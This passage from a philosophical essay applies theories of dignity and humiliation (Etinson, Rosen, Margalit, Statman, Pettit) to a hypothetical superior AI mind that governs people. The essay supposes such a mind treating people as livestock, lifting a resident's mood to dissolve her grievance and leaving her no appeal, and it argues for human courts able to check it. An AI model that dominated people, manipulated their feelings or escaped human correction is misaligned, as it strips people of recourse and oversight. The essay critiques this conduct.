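Etinson (2020), in *What's So Special About Human Dignity?*, goes further and sees no reason to agree that only humans can humiliate. He is thinking of chance misfortunes rather than machines, since many people regard the memory loss of dementia as a terrible humiliation. A machine could be capable of humiliating people even if chance were not. If a machine merely imitated understanding, as Gamburd thinks, responsibility would stay with the people who relied on it.

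Even a machine that is an agent might not be able to humiliate in all three ways. A passer-by can't expel someone from a club, and a superior mind that had never belonged to the human family may likewise have no power to reject anyone from it. It could, however, take away people's control and treat them as livestock.

### Respectful treatment

Rosen distinguishes two meanings of respect. In the first, respect-as-observance, a driver respects the speed limit by staying below it, and a government respects free speech by not interfering with speakers. The second, respect-as-respectfulness, requires people to act towards someone in ways that express respect. An official who grants a refugee everything the law allows while holding her papers by one corner, as if they smelled, has observed her rights but not treated her respectfully.

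A superior mind could go wrong in the opposite way. It could listen gravely, apologise beautifully and leave her with no rights to observe.

Rosen classes failures of respectfulness as symbolic or expressive harms and ranks them below murder. Some involve the customs by which people set themselves apart from animals, such as wearing clothes, eating with table manners, relieving themselves in private and disposing of their dead with ritual. Forcing people to break these customs is a gross indignity. A superior mind might protect people from such indignities better than any human carer, because it would never have to leave an old man lying in a wet bed while it looked after nineteen other patients.

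Rosen also thinks expressive harms are more dangerous than they look. Drawing on the philosopher Jonathan Glover's history of the twentieth century, he observes that people commit violence more easily if they can first symbolically deny their victims' humanity. A benevolent mind would not be preparing for violence, but if its officials got into the habit of jokingly calling villagers "the livestock", they would be easier to turn against the villagers later.

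### What is special about dignity

Etinson compares two cases. In the first, a thief steals Sheila's bicycle. He has violated her rights, but few people would say that he has attacked her human dignity. In the second, Sheila is disabled, the bicycle is an expensive one built for her, and the thief takes it to deprive her of her only means of getting around alone. This does seem to be an attack on her dignity. Etinson concludes that violating dignity is a particular kind of wrong, one that humiliates or degrades people and so attacks their social standing. Theories that equate dignity with having rights can't explain the difference between the cases, since both thefts violate the same right.

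He describes three ways to degrade someone. The first is to hold a disrespectful attitude, which can degrade even if it never shows. A white supremacist who treats his black neighbour as an equal but privately believes him inferior still degrades him. On this view, a superior mind that thought of people as pets would degrade them even if it were always polite, and they might never find out.

The second way is to express disrespect. The third is to take away something a society treats as a mark of respectability, such as decent clothes, a job or independence. Losing these exposes a person to contempt. Sheila's theft is degrading partly because it makes her depend on others.

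The stigma of dependence gives people only a weak reason to feel humiliated by a superior mind. Etinson points out that the marks of respectability are conventions, and he thinks people should challenge those that stigmatise what someone can't control. Few adults today are ashamed that they can't grow their own food, because hardly any of their neighbours can either. If everyone relied on a superior mind for medicine and flood defences, doing so might carry no more shame than buying bread does now.

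Etinson also objects to Margalit's phrase "sound reason". Saying that Sheila has a reason to feel humiliated makes it sound as if she ought to, when the thief is the one who should feel ashamed. He prefers to say that she has a licence to feel humiliated, which she needn't use. This wording is better because it allows the beekeeper to go on living cheerfully under the mind without conceding that it has treated her well.

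The philosopher Daniel Statman argues in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* (2000) that explaining humiliation as a violation of human dignity makes it too "philosophical" and too detached from psychological reality. His own account explains humiliation by what happens to people's self-respect, whatever sort of worth they have. On this account, if the beekeeper's self-respect collapsed after a year in her flat, she would be humiliated even if her worth was intact under every theory.

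Statman also thinks that feeling humiliated is less justified the weaker the other side's bad intentions are. Where there are none, he writes in a passage that Etinson quotes, "humiliation is often out of place". That would excuse most of what a benevolent mind did. His view works well for an accidental elbow on a crowded train but less well for institutions. A government that builds a town hall with no ramp can slight wheelchair users without having thought about them.

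A psychological account of humiliation helps show how care affects people, and anyone designing a superior mind would want to ask them about it. But the account is a risky standard for a ruler that can influence feelings. If such a mind gave the beekeeper something to lift her mood, it would have ended her humiliation on Statman's account. On Margalit's account, she would still have a reason to feel humiliated, and the mind would have made that reason harder for her to notice.

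### Dependence without recourse

Margalit rejects the Stoic view that no society can humiliate a thinking person. He takes seriously, but also rejects, the extreme anarchist view that simply being under an authority's power is humiliating, even if the authority never uses force. He replies that a football referee can send players off without humiliating anyone. He also argues that people are social beings who can't live together for long without institutions, and that what human life requires can't be humiliating, any more than having to eat and sleep can.

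This is a good defence of having a government, but a poor defence of being governed by a superior mind. People need some institutions, but they have lived without a superior mind for thousands of years. Supporters of such a mind could answer that people now need it to prevent floods or epidemics that nobody else can stop. That would justify giving it those tasks, but not letting it make the other large decisions or leaving people no way to appeal. Players who think a referee is biased can complain to the league, and the referee's authority over them ends with the match.

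Philip Pettit, whose account of domination Sparrow uses, illustrates such dependence with the marriage in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Torvald has tremendous power over his wife Nora but denies her nothing, as Prospect's *Just Freedom* explains. Pettit thinks she is still not free. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) reports that the philosopher Niko Kolodny instead emphasizes the evil of subordination or inferiority.

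A person can be unfree without being humiliated, but Pettit connects the two in an earlier essay, quoted in emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019). He writes that to lose one's honour is to be cut out of conversation with one's fellows, to be "denied a voice" or refused an ear. Torvald talks to Nora very affectionately all day, but when they disagree, her words can change the outcome only if he is in the mood to let them.

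Dependence alone doesn't humiliate anyone. A patient under anaesthetic depends entirely on her surgeon, but she agreed to the operation, she will wake up in a few hours, and she can sue him if he was careless. The beekeeper's dependence would be different if it covered most of her life, had no end and left her nobody to complain to. If the mind or its makers could have given her a way to appeal and chose not to, she would have sound reason to consider her self-respect injured, because they would have decided that her objections need never count against the mind's will.

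Perhaps nothing could overrule such a mind, so no appeal would work. Her helplessness would then not be an insult in itself, but somebody would still have decided to build such a ruler or put it in charge. A mind that cared about her self-respect could also try to reduce its own power, for example by letting human courts control the machinery it needed to carry out an eviction. She might reasonably care more about whether a court could stop the mind than about how politely it treated her.
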